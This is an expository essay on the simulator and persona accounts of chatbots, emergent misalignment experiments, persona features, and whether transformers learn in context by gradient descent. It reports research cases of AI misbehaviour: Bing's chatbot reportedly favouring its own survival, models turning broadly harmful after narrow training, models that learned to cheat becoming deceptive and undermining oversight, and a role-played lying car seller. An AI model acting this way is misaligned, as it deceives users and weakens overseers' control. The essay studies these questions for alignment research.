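People can say false things because they are mistaken, lying, or making things up without much thought. Shanahan and colleagues argue that only the last applies literally to a chatbot, since it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, but it can play a character who is mistaken or lying.

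For example, a model that finished training before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may state that France are the champions. It is playing a knowledgeable, honest person whose knowledge stops in 2018.

Regenerating a chatbot's answer several times helps to tell these cases apart. If the chatbot is making something up, its answers should vary a lot. If it is playing an honest but misinformed character, they should stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers may also be stable, but they should change with the listener. For example, a chatbot instructed to overcharge for a used car should lie only about the age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and only about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. An investigator who plays both buyers can therefore expose the deception. The method isn't conclusive, because a model could make up the same answer every time.

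The account of self-preservation is similar. Bing's chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's. Nearly everyone who says "I" in the training text is a human who wants to stay alive, so a chatbot that continues a human-like conversation may express the same wish. It isn't obvious what such a character would try to preserve. Shanahan and colleagues suggest it could be the servers, the process running all current conversations, the one conversation in progress, or a saved copy that someone could restart later.

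Role-played behavior can still cause real harm. If a chatbot can send email or move money, a user could lose real savings to a deceptive character it plays. Shanahan and colleagues also warn that stories of AI turning on people, such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, are so common in the training text that a chatbot might act them out.

### Acknowledged borrowing

Shanahan and colleagues cite janus for describing the model as a simulator and a chatbot as a superposition of simulacra. Their reference list includes janus's post, "Simulators", published on LessWrong on 2 September 2022, and a second LessWrong post by another writer. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his own research, Shanahan states that the role-play view "draws heavily" on "Simulators". The academics therefore took both the idea and the words from the forum, and acknowledged the borrowing.

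The forum post also drew on academic writing. For its image of generated text as a branching tree of possible worlds, it cites *Multiversal Views on Language Models*, which Reynolds and McDonell released in 2021, a year before the post.

The paper adds a good deal to what it borrowed. Janus mentioned superpositions only in passing, whereas Shanahan and colleagues built an example around the idea and showed how to check it by regenerating an answer. They also analyzed deception and self-preservation in much more detail than Janus did. They define the simulator slightly differently, as the combination of the model, the program that samples from it, and the user interface.

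Shanahan and colleagues left out most of janus's argument about training. Their paper has no counterpart to the prediction orthogonality thesis or the comparison with agents, genies and oracles, and it doesn't discuss what a far more powerful predictor would be like, which was janus's main concern. It concentrates on models that have only been pre-trained. They say it is unclear how well the metaphor applies after further training, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

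*Nature* accepted Shanahan and colleagues' paper in September 2023, according to its publication record. This gave academics a standard peer-reviewed source to cite for the idea, but acceptance isn't independent evidence that the idea is true.

### A separate discovery by Andreas

A better candidate for parallel discovery came out three months after "Simulators". Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a language model learns to infer who probably wrote a text. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, made two claims:

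- While predicting the next word, current models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author, or of people mentioned in it.
- These representations affect what the model writes next, as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

Andreas illustrated both with a toy encyclopedia. One-third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one-third believe a different set B, and one-third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions, with no indication of who wrote it. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles to predict the next word.

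The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but the articles the network generated mostly didn't mix A and B at random. About 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and 36 percent only with an author who believed both. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's representation of the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A propositions 89 percent of the time. The network had no consistent beliefs of its own, but it could generate text that reflected the beliefs of a particular type of author.

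For larger models he relied on earlier experiments. In one, Lin and others asked language models questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly. With a standard prompt, about 38 percent of the answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 percent, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 percent. Neither prompt gave away any answers, so the difference came from the kind of author the prompt implied.

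Andreas called this process "agent simulation", which is very close to janus's idea. The claims aren't identical, though:

| | janus | Shanahan and colleagues | Andreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model have goals of its own? | No, if training produced a pure predictor | No | Not as a whole |
| Does the model represent its characters internally? | The definition doesn't require it | They take no position | Partly and approximately |
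| What supports the account? | Argument and long experience with GPT-3 | Argument and examples | A toy experiment and earlier studies |

A table that listed the right probabilities for what follows every possible text would be a simulator in janus's sense, but it would contain nothing like an author's beliefs, so the first of Andreas's claims would be false of it. Conversely, a model could represent other people's beliefs accurately and also have a goal of its own. But the central point of both texts is that a model trained on many people's writing is not one agent and can act like many.

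Andreas's paper appeared in December 2022 in the proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. He thanks conference reviewers for feedback on early versions, so he must have written a draft some time before that, perhaps before janus posted. He could still have heard about the post, but there is no sign of it. His reference list contains no forum posts, and he had plenty of other sources, including a 2017 experiment on product reviews and philosophical work on intention from the 1980s. He and janus seem to have reached the idea independently while thinking about the same new models. Shanahan and colleagues do not cite Andreas, so the best-known academic version of the idea did come through the forum.

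### What would count against the account

Nearly any sentence a model produces is something some character might say, so the simulator account can explain almost any output afterwards. To be useful, it has to rule out some outputs in advance.

Janus rejects the idea that the model is an agent that cares only about prediction. This position is testable, because it would be strong evidence against Janus's view if pre-trained models tried to make their input easier to predict. There is little sign that they do, but few experiments have looked for this directly.

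Chatbots are a harder test because developers train them further after pre-training. This *post-training* rewards responses that people want and turns a general predictor into an assistant. In 2022, janus listed its effect on simulators as an open question. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic propose that post-training selects and refines one of the characters that the model learned in pre-training. They call this character the Assistant. They do not claim that the idea is original, and they cite Andreas, janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

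Their account makes predictions about training. For each training example, we ask what sort of character would give that response, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. The strictest version treats each example as evidence in Bayes' rule:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 98 percent that the Assistant is well-meaning and 2 percent that it is malicious. A user asks for a program, and the example response contains a hidden security flaw. If a well-meaning assistant would write such code 1 percent of the time and a malicious one 50 percent of the time, then a single example raises the probability of malice from 2 percent to about 50 percent:

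(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.5

A second example raises the probability of malice to about 98 percent. But if the user had asked for insecure code to use in a class, both kinds of assistant would probably have written it, and the probability would hardly change. These numbers are invented, and real training adjusts weights by gradient descent instead of applying Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows why the same code could have very different effects depending on the request.

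### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and others found such a difference. They trained chatbots on examples that answered programming requests with insecure code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code themselves and also gave toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

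The educational control is the important one because the reason for the request shouldn't have mattered if insecure code itself had damaged the models. Character selection explains the result, since code written at a teacher's request is weak evidence about the programmer's morals. But as far as Marks and colleagues' discussion shows, nobody had used the simulator account to predict emergent misalignment in print before Betley and others reported it. Marks and colleagues call it a surprising result that their model accounts for. The finding is therefore better evidence for the simulator account than for janus's foresight.

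Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 requests in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on bad advice in response. They tested the models on 44 unrelated questions. Training on bad advice in any of the eight fields led to broad misalignment. For example, a model trained only on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice.

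A competing explanation is that narrow training wears away a chatbot's safety training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before it was trained on bad advice, it was misaligned on 7 percent of the test, and only in a few narrow areas. Afterwards it was about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version after the same training, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

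They also used reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer, with no examples of bad answers to copy. Models rewarded for bad advice still became broadly misaligned. Some began to mention other characters, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", in their written reasoning, which normally refers to answering as ChatGPT. This fits the idea that the characters were already in the models and that a very simple signal could bring one out.

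One result fits this account less well. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, but they weren't broadly misaligned. A defender can reply that these models were playing a cheat, which is a different character from a villain. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the account can be adjusted to fit any result.

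### Looking for the characters inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for the characters in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most in misaligned models. They tested these by *steering*, which means adding a feature to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. Ten features had the strongest effects.

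The most powerful feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Ordinary training could also remove the misalignment, and 200 harmless examples were enough for the models that had learned insecure code.

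The method somewhat favors this conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on pre-training text, so it was most likely to find features that existed before post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the research as a whole, since familiar features may be easier to interpret than new ones. Steering shows that the features matter, but the method could have missed others.

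*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), an independent follow-up, examined four models with public weights. Steering with single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

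In 2025, Anthropic researchers found similar directions, which they called *persona vectors*. As Marks and colleagues describe the work, Chen and others identified one vector each for traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Training data could strengthen or weaken a trait along its vector, as could an instruction in the prompt or a few examples of the trait. This matters for the simulator account because a prompt can only bring out what a model can already do, so training that moves the model along the same vector probably works in a similar way.

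Tice and others (2026) ran the most direct test of the warning that life might imitate art. Marks and colleagues report that the team added extra descriptions of badly behaved AI to one model's pre-training data and of well-behaved AI to another's. After post-training, the first model behaved worse and the second behaved better. Shanahan and colleagues had published their warning three years earlier, and it could easily have been wrong, for instance if post-training had erased the influence of the stories. The warning is the best example of foresight in this pair, and the academic paper deserves at least as much credit for it as the forum post.

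These researchers differ in whom they credit. Wang and colleagues say their persona features build on earlier work on interpreting networks. Their account of the experiments doesn't mention janus, though it cites another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, for a technique. Marks and colleagues connect the same results to the forum post. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) credits janus, Chalmers, and Marks and colleagues with the hypothesis that pre-training teaches models to simulate the people in their data. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites Shanahan and colleagues for the similar point that models learn a range of personas from text.

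### The case for one stable agent

The most serious objection is that post-training may turn the model into something other than a simulator. A pre-trained model may have no goals, but developers then reward it, over many conversations, for behaving as one consistent assistant. If the resulting model has stable preferences and shows them in every context, calling it a simulated agent adds little to calling it an agent.

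Some experiments support this. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks: a simple probability problem for heads, or a program for poisoning a city's water supply for tails. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue as the user, not as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. The same bias appeared across 50 versions of the test with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped. The pre-trained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

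A pure predictor should assign equal odds to heads and tails. But the post-trained model's preferences affected its prediction of a coin flip that the Assistant didn't control, in a passage that the Assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues accept this as evidence against the strictest version of their view, that a chatbot is still only a predictive model.

The Assistant also differs from other characters in how the model recognizes it. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), post-trained models can tell when they are producing text themselves, and some can later pick out their own writing, but pre-trained models can't do either. The paper's own experiments gave models different characters to play and asked which texts each character would claim as its own. The Assistant served as a reference point for these judgments, and none of the 22 other characters tried in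 its place did.

The reply is that the Assistant can be special and still be a character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the internal activity that many characters produce in models such as Llama 3.3 70B. The characters differ most along a direction that runs roughly from the default Assistant to characters very unlike it. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Steering a model away from the Assistant end can make it stop identifying as an AI, and emotional conversations can move it some way in that direction without steering. Post-training therefore seems to have selected a kind of character that the model could already represent, and the model can still move away from it.

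Models can also still play other characters. *LLM Persona Unlearning* addresses the problem that a model may show little sign of an unwanted persona by default but still adopt it when prompted. A model even stops playing the Assistant if the usual conversation format is missing. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", with nothing to mark them as a user's message, it continued them as if they were a line in a data file for a programming notebook. An agent that pursued its own goals everywhere would be unlikely to do this.

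Marks and colleagues suggest that the coin result may arise because the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. The goals would then still belong to a character, but janus's distinction between the model and its characters would be weaker. Preferences that affect every other character and even coin flips are hard to distinguish from the model's own. The evidence so far fits the view that chatbots get most of their personality from characters in the training text but are no longer the neutral simulators that janus described.

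More reinforcement learning could change the balance. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level with no human games to imitate, so any goal-directed behavior they have can't come from a character in a text. Marks and colleagues write that their model didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an informal impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Persona Selection Model* called the effect of further growth an especially important question and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development in which training for agency has a significant effect once it uses more computing power than pre-training.

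A system could also acquire a goal that none of its characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a chatbot that developers train to keep users talking for as long as possible. It might learn to switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention. Each character could be sincere and have no interest in the length of the conversation, but the system as a whole would still act to prolong it. The distinction between simulator and simulacra would still describe that chatbot correctly, but studying its characters one by one wouldn't reveal what it had learned to do.

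## How a transformer can run gradient descent on its input

The academic idea in the third pair comes from von Oswald and colleagues, who claim that a transformer can learn from the examples in its input by gradient descent. Researchers have worked out by hand which weights would make a transformer do this, and have trained small transformers that come very close to it. Whether language models do anything similar is much less clear.

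### One gradient step as a sum

Suppose the input contains N example pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N), followed by a query x_q whose y is missing. Each x may be a list of numbers, and each y is a single number. A linear model predicts y as w · x, and its average squared error on the examples, with the customary factor of ½, is

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is (1/N) Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ. If the weights start at zero, the term w · xᵢ disappears, and one step with learning rate η gives

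w = (η/N) Σ yᵢ xᵢ

The prediction for the query is therefore

w · x_q = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

The right-hand side contains only the examples, the query and a constant. A system that can compute this sum gets the same answer as one step of gradient descent, and it never has to store w.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query is 3. In both examples y is twice x, so the correct answer is 6. The sum is 2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3) = 30. We multiply it by η/2, which gives 3, half the correct answer, when η = 0.2 and 6 when η = 0.4.

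The rate of 0.4 happens to suit these two examples. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6) follow the same rule, but the sum for them is 60, so a rate of 0.4 gives a prediction of 12. A single step with a fixed rate can be right on average over many problems but not on every one.

### The same sum in an attention layer

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each token produces a key k, a value v and a query q, all of which are lists of numbers. To update a token, the layer takes the inner product of that token's query with every token's key, then adds up the values in proportion to the results. In the simplest version, *linear attention*, the layer adds this to the token:

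c Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

This is the sum from the previous section if the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, the last token's query is x_q, and the constant c is η/N.

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that make a transformer run gradient descent on its input. Each token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ. One set of weights copies the x part into the keys and queries, another copies the y part into the values, and a third multiplies the result by η/N. If the linear model starts from nonzero weights, the values contain its errors instead of the yᵢ. The transformer's weights are set before the examples arrive and don't change afterwards.

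Most transformers use *softmax* attention, which first turns the inner products into positive shares that add up to 1. In the example, the inner products 3 and 6 become shares of about 5 and 95 percent. The layer then returns the average of 2 and 4 weighted by these shares, which is about 3.9. Without further scaling, such an average cannot exceed 4, so the exact equivalence holds only for linear attention.

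Several layers can take several steps. After each step, the layer subtracts from every yᵢ the part that the linear model now explains, and the next layer starts again from zero on the rest. With η = 0.2, the first three layers do this:

| Layer | Targets it receives | Added to the prediction | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

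Each layer halves the remaining error. Ordinary gradient descent on w gives the same three predictions.

A month earlier, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) had presented a more complicated construction, which needs several layers to take one gradient descent step on one example. It also included a construction for a different method, ridge regression. These constructions prove that a transformer can implement such algorithms, but a trained transformer might do something else.

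### What small transformers learn

In August 2022, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues made linear regression the standard test problem for in-context learning with *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights from scratch on these problems, with no text. For each problem, they drew a new random rule w and random inputs x, each a list of 20 numbers, and trained the network to predict each output y = w·x from its x and the earlier (x, y) pairs.

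Twenty noiseless examples are just enough to determine such a rule exactly. After 20 examples, the trained network had an error of 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1. After 40 examples, its error was 0.0006. The network can't have done this by recalling rules from training, because even the closest of the 32 million rules it had seen would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new rule.

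Garg and colleagues studied what a transformer can learn, not how it learns, but one of their comparisons offers evidence about how. They tested a simple method that sets w to the average of the products yᵢxᵢ, which is the same as taking one gradient step from zero with a learning rate of 1. The transformer did far better than this method, so it was not simply taking that step.

Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with several known methods. Jacob Andreas, who had the idea of language models as agent models, was one of the researchers. On the two examples above, the methods give different answers for the query 3:

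| Method | How it works | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | Moves w from 0 to 1 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbor | Copies the y of the closest example | 4 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | w = 10/(5 + 1) | 5 |
| Least squares | w = 10/5 | 6 |

Here 10 is the sum of the xᵢyᵢ and 5 is the sum of the xᵢ². Least squares computes the w with the lowest loss directly. Ridge regression adds λ to the denominator, which pulls w toward zero. This makes sense if the examples contain errors and small weights are more likely than large ones.

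Their main network had 16 layers and worked on lists of eight numbers. On noiseless data, its predictions matched least squares closely and gradient descent much less well. On noisy data, they matched ridge regression instead, with the value of λ that is optimal under Bayesian statistics for that amount of noise. Among networks of different depths, those with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

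They then looked inside trained networks for the quantities such methods need. A small second network could read the sum of the yᵢxᵢ from the activity around layer 7, and the final w from around layer 12. This order is consistent with both gradient descent and ridge regression, so it doesn't show which one the network used.

Von Oswald and colleagues found a much closer match to gradient descent because they started with a simpler network. They trained a single layer of linear attention on problems with ten examples, each a list of ten numbers, then compared it with their hand-built layer on 10,000 new problems. The two layers made nearly identical predictions and reacted in nearly the same way to changes in the query. Averaging their weights, after correcting for scale, produced a layer that worked equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, both layers got worse together,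 as one would expect if both had a learning rate tuned to smaller inputs.

This is convincing evidence about that layer, though a later proof makes the result less surprising. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) shows that one layer of linear attention can't do better on such problems than one gradient step, so training that works well should produce a layer that performs that step.

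Deeper linear networks did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at each step:

x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

X contains all the example inputs, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a small number. The change shrinks x most in the directions where the inputs vary most. If the inputs vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, the loss is a hundred times as curved there. A learning rate small enough for the more curved direction makes progress far too slow in the other. GD++ reduces this imbalance in curvature. With softmax attention, the trained networks still resembled the construction, but less closely.

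This kind of correction is called *preconditioning*. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) analyzed which weights minimize the training loss. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the best single layer takes one preconditioned step, and each layer in a stack can take one. The correction can be built into the weights because the network learns during training which directions usually vary most.

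### Training on sequences

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the networks directly to learn from examples, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) narrowed this gap by training transformers to predict sequences of numbers.

Consecutive items in a sequence can serve as examples of the rule that generates it. In 1, 2, 4, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) show that each number is twice the one before, so the next should be 8. In the experiments, each item was a list of numbers, and a random linear rule plus some noise turned each list into the next. Every sequence had a new rule, so a network could predict well only by working out the rule from the sequence.

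The first layer of a standard transformer learned to combine each item with the one before it, producing the pairs that gradient descent needs. Later layers behaved as if fitting a linear model to those pairs. Simplified networks with one layer of linear attention almost exactly matched one step of gradient descent. In six-layer linear networks, the weights were so regular that 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 in each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within a layer.

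In the standard transformers, seven attention layers did about as well as seven steps of a preconditioned algorithm. The match is more impressive because that algorithm was tuned to predict well, not to imitate the transformer. But equal accuracy doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. Better evidence is that both the next item and the preconditioned inputs became easier to read from the network's activity at deeper layers, as the theory predicts.

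The networks could also solve ordinary regression problems that they had never trained on, though not very well. Given x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, a network that pairs every item with the next also wrongly treats y₁ and x₂ as an example. The theory predicts that this false pair will hurt performance, and the error did rise before it fell. Adding a trained separator token after each pair improved the results. False pairs may be one reason that language models also sometimes get worse after the first few examples before they improve.

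These sequences were still very different from text. They consisted of continuous quantities and lacked the layered structure of language, and the networks only had to learn to fit a rule. Von Oswald and colleagues presented their networks as a toy model and said the process needed more study outside that setting.

### Looking for gradient descent in language models

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai et al., 2022) made the boldest claim about language models, arguing that in-context learning in GPT models works like fine-tuning, the further training of a whole model on new examples. Von Oswald and colleagues made a different claim, that the transformer fits a small linear model inside its own activity.

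A post on the Alignment Forum examined both papers soon afterwards and found no convincing evidence that GPT learns by gradient descent on its activations. This disappointed its author, who had hoped to find a mesa-optimizer in a real model. The author accepted the one-layer result, but pointed out that a linear attention layer and a gradient step on a linear model are both linear operations, so a match between them is much less surprising than it sounds. With softmax attention, the measured similarity came close to 1 but didn't reach it, and the author took this to mean that the network was running a different algorithm.

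Another objection in the post is that GD++ adds adjustable parameters, which make a good fit easier. The concern is reasonable, but GD++ needed only one extra parameter for a two-layer network that reused the same weights and ten in total for a five-layer network, far fewer than the number of weights to be explained.

The post's most important objection was that it isn't obvious how to write working out the task as a regression problem. Someone who shows GPT the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's doesn't need to teach it that the answer is Berlin. The model uses the examples to work out that it should answer the question, rather than continue with more questions or a joke. In the toy experiments, the task was never in doubt, and everything the network had to learn was in the examples.

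The post's author thought that the paper by Dai and others mostly relabeled attention as gradient descent. Dai and others had found that examples in the prompt change a model's activity in directions more similar to those of fine-tuning than to those of random changes. The post's author replied that any two changes that improve a model's answers might be more alike than random ones.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues tested the claim with a better comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023). They repeated the measurements on the same kind of 1.3-billion-weight language model and on copies with random weights, which can't learn from examples. On five language tasks, the similarity of the changes in the attention layers' output averaged about 0.09 for both the trained and the random models. But the trained models scored higher on three of the five tasks in a second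 measure, which compares attention patterns. The paper also showed that the original scoring method could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

They also identified a more basic difference. When a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers. The researchers designed a form of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from that prediction. This raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. The results are strong evidence against the claim by Dai and others, but not against the idea that the transformer's activations contain a small linear model, which these measures weren't designed to detect.

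Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, challenged both claims, starting with the hand-built weights. For a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion weights, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in two of the constructed weight matrices would have to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer zeros. The construction also multiplies by η/N, where N is the number of examples, so a network with fixed weights would need N to be set in advance. The 2023 construction by von Oswald and colleagues avoids this problem because it adds up the errors instead of averaging them. The constructions aren't unique, so a real model might run the algorithm with quite different weights.

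Shen and colleagues then examined the effect of the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples at once, so their order makes no difference. Language models, however, often change their answers when the examples come in a different order. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time also depends on order, but when Shen and colleagues tested two such methods on LLaMA-7B, the model's in-context answers varied more with order than the results of either method.

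Finally, they gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the words to which the model assigned the highest probability, which clearly differed between the two methods. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples. On a news classification task, its accuracy rose from 42 percent with eight examples to 69 percent with 512, and only then roughly matched in-context learning with a few examples.

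To test the idea of a small internal model, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned only the value weights of a single layer, and the gap remained. But their choices of weights were educated guesses about where such a model might be, and they couldn't search every part of the network. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. The evidence counts strongly against the idea that in-context learning is the same as fine-tuning, but the narrower idea of a small internal model is mostly untested in language models. *From Words to Numbers* (2024) reports that language models can be good at regression from examples in a prompt, and likewise describes their use of gradient descent as a matter of debate.

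### Other explanations of in-context learning

A model may instead use the examples to recognize a task it already knows. Shen and colleagues describe a version of this idea by Xie and others, in which the model performs implicit Bayesian inference. Pre-training teaches it many possible tasks, and each example makes some of them more likely. This is a better explanation than gradient descent of how a model answers the question about Germany's capital. It also resembles the simulator account, in which a prompt narrows down the possible characters.

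The two explanations don't always conflict, because Bayesian inference specifies the best answer and gradient descent is one way to compute an answer. In Akyürek and colleagues' noisy problems, the Bayesian answer was ridge regression, which gradient descent can approximate in several steps. The 2023 paper describes its algorithm in both ways. When the explanations do conflict, the network's depth seems to determine which one fits. A one-layer network can't compute the Bayesian answer and instead computes something closer to a single gradient step.

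Transformers may instead use a faster method, such as Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss. In the example, the gradient at w = 0 is −5 and the curvature is 2.5, so a single step takes w straight to 2, with no learning rate to choose. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) cites a study by Fu and others in which, according to its title, transformers learn such higher-order methods. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) is about the same possibility.

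The difference from von Oswald and colleagues' later results is smaller than the names suggest, because GD++ already corrects for curvature and the 2023 construction uses its layers to approximate the same division that Newton's method performs. Both sides agree that deep transformers do more than plain gradient descent on these problems, but they disagree about which improved method fits best. The term "gradient descent" may be too broad to distinguish these methods.

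A third explanation involves *induction heads*, circuits that find an earlier item similar to the current one and copy what came after it. For the query 3, an induction head would pick the example with x = 2 and answer 4. The 2023 paper argues that copying works badly when each item contains many numbers, because close matches become rare, and that fitting a linear rule does not have this problem. But von Oswald and colleagues found the first step of an induction head, which combines neighboring tokens, in their networks. Text also contains far more repetition than random sequences do, so copying may be more useful to a language model.

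### Work since 2025

Recent theory covers more realistic transformers, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, study what happens when an attention layer passes its output to an ordinary layer with weights W. Let a be the attention output without the examples, and let δ be the change that the examples cause. The next layer then computes W(a + δ). It would produce the same result from a alone if its weights changed by

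ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For instance, suppose a is 2, δ is 1 and W is 4. With the examples, the layer computes 4 × (2 + 1) = 12. Without them, it would need a weight of 6 to get the same result, and the formula gives the required change of 4 × 1 × 2/4 = 2. The equation is exact and also applies to softmax attention. Of all the weight changes that would produce the same result, the formula gives the smallest.

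Dherin and colleagues call this change implicit because the network never makes it. The change describes a different calculation with the same output. They also show that adding the examples one token at a time produces a series of changes that can be written as gradient descent. However, they acknowledge that any series of added changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. The equation holds even for an untrained network with random weights, so it doesn't establish that a model improves at a task by gradient descent. That would require the loss to measure success at the task, which they prove only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where they recover the single step of von Oswald and colleagues.

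Other papers extend the idea to different kinds of learning. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent that compares examples through a similarity function. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that show a model its earlier answers and their scores. They construct attention weights that favor high-scoring answers much as REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions and concerns the direction of change in the model's activity.

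The textbook-style treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still explains the subject through linear regression and notes that this deliberately removes the meaning of language. This simplification is good for a proof, but it leaves out most of what people use language models for.

### Learning to learn before the forums

In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network on many different functions. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its activity forward as memory. At each step, the network received a new x and the correct y for the previous x. They then froze the weights, and the network could still learn a new function from a series of examples. Garg and colleagues used nearly the same design 21 years later, with a transformer in place of the recurrent network.

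In 2016, *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, by Wang and others, and *RL²*, by Duan and others, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Both papers trained recurrent networks on many related tasks, such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The networks received the reward from each choice as input. With its weights frozen, a trained network would try a new set of machines and then favor the ones that paid best. Reinforcement learning had produced a network that ran its own learning procedure within an episode, three years before Hubinger and colleagues coined the term mesa-optimizer.

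The link to attention also came from academia. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed *fast weights*, temporary weights that one network sets for another while it reads a sequence. Schlag and others showed in 2021 that linear attention does the same thing, because summing the products of values and keys creates a temporary weight matrix. In the running example, this matrix is the single number 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, and multiplying it by η/N gives w after the first gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues say they built heavily on this work.

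They cite Hubinger and colleagues only for the name. Akyürek and colleagues, working in parallel, started from earlier research on learning to learn and from Garg and colleagues' experiments. Their paper cites neither forum posts nor Hubinger and colleagues, so at least one of the two groups seems to have reached the hypothesis without help from the forums.

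## Whether learning in context makes a model a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues coined the word "mesa-optimizer" to describe a possible danger, and von Oswald and colleagues later adopted it. A transformer that fits a line to the examples in its input may count as a mesa-optimizer, depending on how strictly one reads the original definition.

### The 2019 definition

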